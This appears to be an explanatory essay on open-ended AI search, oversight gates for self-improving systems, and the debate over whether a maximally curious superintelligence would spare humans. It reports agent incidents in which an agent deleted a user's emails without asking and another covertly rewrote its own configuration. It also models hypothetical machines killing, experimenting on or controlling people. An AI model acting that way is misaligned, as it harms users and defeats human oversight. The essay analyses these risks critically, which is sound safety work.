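| Unpredictability | Later outputs are harder to foresee | Keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe |
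| Loss of control | Guidance goes out of date as agents and environments change | Principles that still apply in new situations |
| Misalignment | Values can shift after a safety check | Keep updating the alignment training |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences have large later effects | Limit how complex results may become |
| Wasted resources | Useful results may come late or never | Cheap monitors that pass on only doubtful cases |
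| Social harm | Discoveries outpace people's ability to judge them | People decide which results the system may build on |
| Conflict between speed, novelty and safety | More of any two means less of the third | Decide the balance openly for each use |

The argument for unpredictability is weaker than it looks, because the definition implies unpredictability only for an observer who stops learning. An observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting a learnable system. Unpredictable outputs can also be harmless, as when a program composes endlessly surprising songs. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that a system will drift from human values.

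The conflict between speed, novelty and safety has been called structural, but without proof. It is plausible with the methods available at any given time, since checking results takes time, but better methods can improve safety and novelty together. ActSafe is a small example of a curious agent that used what it learned to prove more of its policies safe.

Their examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. In one reported case, an agent was supposed to ask before acting, lost that instruction when it condensed its memory, and began deleting its user's emails. Another reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither case shows an agent seeking novelty. The second is closer to the danger Sheth and colleagues describe, because the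 agent altered the rules meant to guide it.

Sheth and colleagues respond to several objections. Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to learn to cooperate on their own, but cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in an unrestricted one. Others doubt that anyone can constrain such systems without ruining them, or worry that caution will delay useful science. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict open-ended research in general, and that finding risks early can prevent heavy-handed regulation later.

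The best reply is that open-ended search already improves safety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points to Rainbow Teaming, which uses such a search to generate data that can make language models safer. Sheth and colleagues recommend the same method for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The search here produces only text prompts, and people can test the model's responses before releasing the model. The two sides therefore agree about searches whose results stay inside a test, but disagree about how far safety methods must advance before a search can act on the outside world.

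*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) supports the stricter view with a more specific argument about future systems that would extend their own standards of evaluation. It warns that the mechanism that made these systems open-ended would also make them hard to constrain, and concludes that human oversight and limits on self-modification have to be part of the design from the start.

### What an observer can prevent

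Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems remain so only while they can "educate" their observers. This definition is not a safeguard, because nothing stops a system when people can no longer learn from its outputs. The system is then no longer open-ended to them, but it can still be open-ended to another machine or even to itself.

Hughes and colleagues also require that the observer in the definition not intervene in the system. Any protection therefore has to come from a separate arrangement that lets someone pause the system or reject its results.

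Learnability is also a weak condition. It requires each further output to help the observer a little, but doesn't require the observer to keep up. Suppose that an observer who has studied $t$ outputs predicts output $T$ with an error of $T^2 - t$. Each output studied reduces the error by 1, and later outputs are always harder to predict, so the system is both learnable and novel. Yet the observer gets worse at predicting the next output, with an error of 111 after ten outputs and 10,101 after a hundred.

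A system could meet the definition by producing a series of increasingly dangerous pathogens from which biologists learned a great deal, though they might learn it too late to contain each one. Observers also decide which features to predict, so they could ignore a hazard, just as the student in an example from Hughes and colleagues reads papers for their methods and ignores the font.

People can study a system closely and still miss simple weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers found strategies, learnable by amateurs, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Observers can learn from a system for years even though it hasn't explored every part of a problem.

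A machine observer could also find a system's outputs highly learnable when people couldn't follow them at all. Clune reports that he and his colleagues trained one network to generate practice images for another that had to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to people, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real images of digits.

Giving observers the power to reject changes would make them a real safeguard. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets out what such a gate has to achieve. At step $n$, let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and $\text{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts a beneficial one. The paper requires

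$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, and the second lets the system keep improving. Reviewers who always miss 2 percent of unsafe changes fail the first condition. By the 35th unsafe proposal, they will more likely than not have accepted one. If they miss 2 percent at first and halve that rate at every step, their chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most 4 percent, the sum of those rates. They could also meet the first condition by rejecting everything, but then the system would never improve.

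The paper reports proofs that in some settings no gate can meet both conditions, and it constructs gates that meet them in others. Proposals may also get more complicated as the system improves, which would cause human reviewers to make more errors. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that people could lose oversight of a system if its abilities grow faster than their ability to supervise it.

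Automated reviewers could improve along with the system they review. But according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), nobody yet knows how to evaluate safety reliably when the two evolve together, or how independent they have to be. A reviewer that learns from the system's outputs may come to miss the same problems the system does.

### Whether human interest bounds the search

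People can also steer a search by choosing which results it builds on. Hughes and colleagues expect human interests to narrow the search greatly, and point out that language models have learned many of those interests from human writing. A model can therefore act as a "proxy observer" inside the system and favour results that people would probably find interesting.

Such a filter keeps the system from wasting time on obscure results, but an interesting result can still be dangerous. Suppose a search produces a million candidates, of which 100 are dangerous. People find 2 percent of the harmless candidates interesting and 10 percent of the dangerous ones, because powerful results tend to attract attention. The filter then keeps about 20,000 harmless candidates and 10 dangerous ones. It removes 90 dangerous candidates, but the dangerous share rises fivefold, and the search will build on the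 candidates that remain.

The proxy can also fail to reflect what people value. Sheth and colleagues warn that it may favour novel but misleading results, and that language models can learn to mislead their evaluators. People's tastes might also adapt over time to what the system produces, in which case human selection would still shape the search but would no longer be an independent check on it.

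A result is also hard to judge before anyone knows how people will use it. Clune notes that the microwave oven came from radar technology. Open-ended search keeps results that have no obvious use yet for this reason, and for the same reason a selector can't reliably tell which of them will later become dangerous.

Direct human selection also takes a lot of time. According to Sheth and colleagues, the program-writing system FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Reviewing each iteration for one minute would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. For bin packing, a computer can count the bins and discard bad programs, but there is no such simple test for whether a scientific discovery is safe.

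Selection usually happens after the system has already tried something. This is harmless when a bad trial only crashes a simulator, but it is too late when an experiment releases a toxin. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a crash-free novelty search that addresses this problem by counting every bad trial as a failure, even if the search later discards it. Limiting the actions available to a system offers firmer protection than selecting among actions it has already taken. AlphaGo's search, for example, stayed within bounds because its actions were moves on a board.

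### Positions on self-improving systems

By 2026, the debate had shifted to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs a better one still. This process doesn't have to be open-ended, since a system can keep rewriting itself to do better on a fixed test. The dangers of self-improvement are therefore an argument against novelty-seeking only where novelty guides the improvements.

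*Quo Vadis?* (2026) says that existing systems don't yet improve themselves autonomously without restriction and pose no immediate threat, but it describes the long-term debate as serious.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how far apart companies and their critics are. The startup Recursive says on its website that it is pioneering "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects ordinary life to change more slowly than the technology, because better AI can't hurry an election or reveal what a drug does over decades. It also encourages work on ways to slow down or pause development.

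Conitzer thinks researchers lack even a clear way to reason about the outcome. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. Suggestions ranged from fixing security weaknesses in computer systems to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

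Conitzer suspects that the participants had different futures in mind. Some may have pictured a stronger version of today's AI, and others an AI that runs factories but still reasons in terms people understand. In the most extreme case, the AI's concepts would be beyond us, and asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Human approval could fail well before that point. He notes that judges may already defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and he expects people to find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system that argues its successor is safe.

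He also uses a game with two developers to ask whether they would hold back if they thought the risk too high. A developer who starts a self-improvement process gains 1, and each process started lowers both developers' payoffs by $r$. Starting therefore raises a developer's payoff by $1-r$, whatever the other does, so both will start if $r$ is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with $1-2r$, which is a loss if $r$ is above 0.5. When $r$ is between 0.5 and 1, each developer has reason to start even though both would be better off if neither did.

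The game changes if the danger is shared, so that a second process adds no risk. With $r = 1.5$, neither developer would want to start first, but once one has started, the other gains 1 by joining. Clune's expectation that somebody will build the technology anyway could then help bring that about. Conitzer points out that restraint is equally stable in this version of the game, as long as each developer expects the other to hold back.

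## Whether a maximally curious superintelligence would keep humans

Elon Musk has argued that an AI far more intelligent than people would be safest if it were as curious as possible, because it would want to see what humanity does next. If he is right, the curiosity that worries critics would protect us. The stated mission of his company xAI, which makes the Grok models, is to understand the universe.

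### Musk's proposal and its later versions

In April 2023 Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe. As Fortune (2023) summarised it, his idea was that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. That July he presented xAI in a live audio talk on Twitter, reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023). He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and guessed that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined would be less interesting than humanity.

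In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes two reasons Musk gave for preferring curiosity to a moral code. One was that anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. Musk also feared that a machine with a precise idea of good would have a precise idea of evil too, and might flip from one to the other.

In November 2025, Elon Musk told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that "truth and beauty and curiosity" are the most important things for AI, according to Soap Central's *Elon Musk lists the "three most important" things for AI*. The quotation site Quotewise attributes a longer, undated version to him, in which truth keeps the AI sane, curiosity leads it to foster humanity, and a sense of beauty makes the future great.

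Musk made the argument in most detail on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said a machine must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to know where humanity is going. Wiping people out, he argued, would give it a minuscule number of extra robots, all alike, and it would lose everything it could have learned from watching humans. He called these probabilities, not certainties. He doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he pointed out that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees.

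In an interview that aired that October, published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the core principles of a safe AI. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him telling Tablet magazine in December that he wanted to "imbue AI with those values", meaning freedom of action and thought. 虎嗅网 summarises him as suggesting that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal explicitly includes people, unlike curiosity or truth-seeking.

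Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would come to love humans because they are such good simplifiers. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea, so theirs is a critics' summary. The idea fits Schmidhuber's reward for improved predictions, since a species that does science could help a machine improve its predictions, but that reward would end once people had nothing more to teach it.

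The strongest optimistic argument is that a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would keep humans because destroying them would destroy an irreplaceable source of information it had yet to study. Evolution took billions of years to produce humans, and the eight billion alive today keep producing languages, theories and quarrels that nobody predicted. The argument also holds that a machine that could build elsewhere would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

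For curiosity to protect humans, someone must be able to give a machine that drive, the machine must find humans interesting, its interest must give it a reason to keep them, and that reason must extend to treating them well. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent.

### Whether anyone can give a machine this drive

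Alexander doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. He imagines a machine that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could do this by destroying the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was left. Another machine might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters.

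A machine rewarded for knowing everything differs from the machines in most of the curiosity literature, which are rewarded for learning. Suppose there are 100 unknown facts about a city. Studying the city would reveal 90 and leave 10 unknown, while flattening it would leave nothing to know. A machine rewarded for having as few unknowns as possible would therefore flatten the city, while one rewarded for learning as many facts as possible would study it. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could describe either goal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, arguing that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

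Alexander also suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something dull, such as random noise, satisfies the definition better than anything people would find interesting. Several of the ideal agents in the alarm environment showed this on a small scale when they preferred a flickering display to a free answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as evidence that xAI can't yet give a machine the goals the company chooses. In July 2025 the chatbot repeatedly attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" (Fortune, 2025). According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the problem went deeper than its instructions. The episode shows that a company can ask for truth and get something else, but it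 is little evidence about curiosity, because the instructions concerned what Grok should assert, not what it should try to find out.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay on the subject, thinks critics infer too much from such incidents. He argues that if a chatbot's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that instilling goals is hard, its good behaviour there is evidence that it is easier. He also notes that language models learn human concepts early, from human writing, so developers can aim training at a concept the model already has. Evolution could not do this, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. He gives helpfulness and honesty as examples, and curiosity might be another. But he acknowledges that a model can learn a concept without adopting it as a goal.

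On the podcast, Musk proposed training future systems against reality. He argued that a rocket with a design error blows up whatever anyone says about it, so a machine that designs working rockets has to respect the truth. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that a machine could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it was doing. He added that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists. Musk replied that those scientists were trapped in systems they did not necessarily believe in. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that skill at finding truths in one field brings no particular concern for people. Musk also wants tools that trace a model's errors to their source, which would help with any goal a developer chose.

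Musk's case for truth rests partly on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL, is ordered to bring the astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them know about it, so it concludes that it should bring them there dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz reads the plot as a warning about machines that do what people asked for rather than what they wanted, and on his reading an instruction to be maximally curious could go wrong in the same way.

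Perhaps nobody needs to instil curiosity because every intelligent machine would develop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. An intelligent machine does have to investigate things, they say, but it can do so by calculating what information is worth:

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_o\bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

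Here $o$ is what the machine might observe, $a$ is what it might then do, and $U$ measures how far it achieves its goals. They imagine an odd patch of soil that might hide treasure. Say there is a 1 percent chance of coins worth 500, digging costs 20, and a scan that would show the coins costs 1. Digging blindly isn't worthwhile, but the scan is worth $0.01 \times (500-20) = 4.8$, so the machine buys it. At a chance of 0.1 percent, the scan is worth only 0.48, less than it costs, so the machine skips it. The machine may look curious when it scans, but it does so only for the coins it might find.

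A superintelligence that explored only to improve its plans would stop studying people once doing so no longer helped. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that wants to consume the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and use a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then turn all its other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that a machine that starts with a basic drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient calculation. That depends on whether the machine values exploration only as a means or for its own sake. By their own argument, a machine that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. A machine that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep valuing it. So if training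 did produce Musk's drive as a terminal goal, it could well last. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that training might give a machine some such goal among others, but they would expect it to differ from human curiosity.

### Whether humans would rank as interesting

Musk argues that a curious superintelligence would keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks. He told Patel that he loves Mars but that it is "kind of boring" next to Earth. Patel objected that the machine could turn the same atoms into something else, so humans would have to be more interesting than whatever it could make instead. When Musk said that identical robots would be dull, Patel replied that it could make a million different kinds, and Mowshowitz later raised the same objection. Musk's argument therefore shows at most that a curious machine would prefer a populated Earth to an empty one.

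Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would be nowhere near the best source of truths for a machine that maximised learning them, whatever exact measure it used. They draw an analogy with symmetry, which people are unlikely to confuse with kindness. Humans are symmetrical and make car wheels, which are even more symmetrical, but a machine that loved symmetry wouldn't necessarily keep humans, because it could rearrange their atoms into more symmetrical things. Yudkowsky and Soares think "truth" sounds more promising than "symmetry" only because it is a nicer word.

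How humans rank depends heavily on the measure. If each human brain holds a quadrillion bits of information, all eight billion hold $8 \times 10^{24}$ bits. Describing the exact state of the atoms in 25 litres of helium at room temperature takes about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ bits, so a machine that counted every unknown bit equally would find the helium more informative than the human race. Musk's argument requires a measure like Schmidhuber's, which counts improvement in prediction and ranks humans above the helium. The machine can't get better at predicting the individual atoms, and the laws of gases fill only a few pages, but it can learn a great deal about how people behave.

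Even then, the machine might not care about the parts of human life that people value. Alexander suggests that the most complex thing about us could be how our fingerprints form, and the machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats. He also asks whether, after a thousand years of studying humans, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting.

### What an information maximiser would do with people

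Alexander argues that a superintelligence's curiosity about humans would not protect them, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies rarely fare well. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

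A rough model with invented numbers shows when a maximally curious superintelligence would keep humans. Let $H = 100$ be what it would learn by leaving humanity alone and watching. Let $E$ be what it would learn by experimenting on people, which would teach it about causes but spoil the history it could have watched. If it scanned everyone, killing them in the process, it could recover a share $f$ of $H$ through simulations. This would also free the planet for other research, which would yield $R$ if it used the whole Earth. The simulations would take up a tenth of the Earth, so scanning and simulating would yield $fH + 0.9R$ in total.

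| Treatment of humanity | $E=80$, $f=0.3$, $R=10$ | Experiments teach more: $E=150$ | Simulations are accurate: $f=0.95$ | Earth is worth more elsewhere: $R=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone and watch | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experiment on them | 80 | **150** | 80 | 80 |
| Scan and simulate them | 39 | 39 | **104** | 930 |
| Use their resources for other research | 10 | 10 | 10 | **1,000** |

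Each column after the first changes one assumption, and each time a different treatment wins. Leaving people alone beats simulating them only if

$$(1-f)\,H > 0.9\,R$$

This holds up to $R = 78$ when simulations are poor ($f = 0.3$), but only up to $R = 5.6$ when they are accurate ($f = 0.95$).

Musk's best point is that $R$ is small, because humanity uses so few of the resources a superintelligence could reach. But the superintelligence would compare $R$ with what it could learn from people, not with the value of everything else it has. If the Sun's whole output would support research worth a trillion units, the sunlight that reaches Earth would still support research worth about 450, more than four times the value of watching humanity.

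The best reply to Alexander concerns $f$. Scans record what people are like now, but not what a living civilisation would go on to do. A simulation can show how a society like ours might develop, but small errors would soon make it diverge from what we would have done. This might not matter to a machine curious about general laws, like a geneticist breeding fruit flies, since many simulated histories would probably teach it more than one real one. But a machine interested in this particular civilisation, like a naturalist who follows one troop of apes for decades, would lose the history it was curious about.

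The machine also has a reason for restraint because nobody can rebuild a destroyed civilisation. If it is unsure of its simulations, it risks a loss it can't make good. If, in the third column, it gives a 10 percent chance to $f$ being only 0.3, its expected yield from simulating falls from 104 to 97.5, and it leaves people alone. But it could remove the doubt by scanning a few thousand people and checking the simulations against everyone else, which is close to what Alexander suggests it would do. Humanity's uniqueness protects the species but not any particular village.

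The machine can also use the treatments in turn. Watching people leaves its other options open, so a patient machine would watch first and turn to the destructive options only when they would teach it more. Suppose it learns 1 unit from watching in the first year and 1 percent less each year after that, for the same total of 100 units. If the Earth would yield a steady 0.1 units a year in other research, the machine stops watching after 229 years. If the Earth would yield only a tenth as much, the machine stops after 458 years, so people have only twice as long.

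A civilisation that kept surprising the machine would last longer. If the machine's uncertainty is finite, it must eventually learn less from both the civilisation and its other research, and the civilisation's survival depends on which runs out first. Alexander recalls that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

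The model leaves out what people might do to the machine. If its future research is worth a million units, and free humans have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending that research, for example by building a rival, leaving them free reduces its expected value by 100 units. That cancels the value of everything the machine would learn by watching them. Instrumental convergence therefore again gives it a reason to control people, even where curiosity gives it a reason to keep them alive. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), Musk thinks that humans could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence turned out to be fragile. A 1 in 10,000 chance that people would rescue the research is worth 100 units, which would offset the risk of leaving them free. However, a few guarded settlements might provide that safeguard as well as eight billion free people.

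### Whether interest would extend to their welfare

A curious machine that kept people would still need a reason to treat them well. Alexander says it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or find both interesting and assign half of humanity to each, with one half as the control group. An equal split makes statistical sense because it gives the most precise estimate of the difference between two conditions for a fixed number of people. If only 1 percent lived in misery, the machine would need about 25 times as many people to measure the difference as precisely.

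Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans kept by a curious superintelligence to farmed chickens. Farmers keep chickens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, but they keep them in cramped conditions and have bred birds that lay faster than any did a thousand years ago. Some meat chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk. If humans really were the best source of some kind of truth, a machine would have similar reasons to breed better ones and house them using few resources. Treatment of chickens improves when people who care about chickens apply pressure, and wanting eggs doesn't make people care about chickens.

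The same is true of Musk's example of chimpanzees. People protect some chimpanzees partly because they care about them, not only because they find them informative. People have also used chimpanzees in medical experiments and cleared much of the forest they lived in. Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for. Musk answered that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to do so.

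A maximally curious superintelligence would have some reason to prefer human flourishing to uniform misery, because free, healthy people arguably produce more to study. A prisoner's day is easy to predict, while people in a prosperous society write novels, found religions and change their minds. But the same preference for variety would also give the machine a reason to want wars, famines and revolutions. Even a machine that wanted to watch free people would have no reason to warn them of an approaching asteroid if it expected to learn more from the impact.

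Beauty, the third ingredient, may help less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with aesthetic preferences would not need to keep humans around to make art, as people often expect, because it would have its own idea of beauty and better ways to produce it. A machine that found human happiness beautiful would want to preserve it, but a designer who could instil that taste could presumably instil concern for human happiness directly.

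### Curiosity as one value among several

Most of these objections apply to a machine that is *maximally* curious. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, as long as it isn't the whole plan for AI safety. Scientists can be curious without harming people to learn about them because they also care about other things.

Even slight direct concern for people could be enough to protect them. If the yield of the machine's research is proportional to its energy, sparing Earth's sunlight reduces that yield by about half a billionth. A machine that gave human welfare even a billionth of the weight it gave to research would then leave the light alone, provided people posed it no threat. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine has to care about us "at least a little" to keep us alive and well. They doubt that developers can instil that care accurately, and a slightly wrong version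 might favour humans who are easier to please than the present ones. Curiosity makes little difference here, since the same slight concern would protect people from a machine whose goal was to make titanium cubes.

Carlsmith suggests another way for curiosity to be safe. He accepts that a machine that optimises the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong goals would produce a world of almost no value to us, and maximal curiosity is a goal of that kind. But he thinks developers only need a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives can be strange as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. He compares this with image classifiers, which process images differently from people and make some mistakes that people wouldn't, but are still accurate enough to be useful.

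The refusal Carlsmith has in mind applies to actions. A machine with it would not scan a village by force, however much it expected to learn, just as an honest person doesn't tell one lie now to prevent five later. In the table, a penalty for harming people would have to exceed 4 units in the third column and 900 in the fourth, whereas a flat refusal works in both. Carlsmith concedes that a strongly motivated machine may find a harmful route that its refusals don't cover. For instance, a curious machine forbidden to kill anyone might persuade people to stop having children and wait for them to die out. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than people to turn down such options, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about systems of intermediate ability.

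Alexander also argues that developers should work on obedience first. If Musk built a machine that followed orders, he could order it to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. He could not reverse the decision if he built the curious machine first. Obedient machines are also useful in offices today, which lets developers find their faults before anyone builds a superintelligence. A machine that might prefer studying insects to doing its job would get less of this testing.

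Musk thinks it foolish to expect humans to keep control of machines with a million times humanity's intelligence. If he is right, what happens to people will depend on what those machines value once they stop following orders, which is a reason to choose their values carefully. His own preference seems to have shifted towards a machine that aims to maximise human freedom. Such a machine would have to keep people alive and able to act, however dull it found them.
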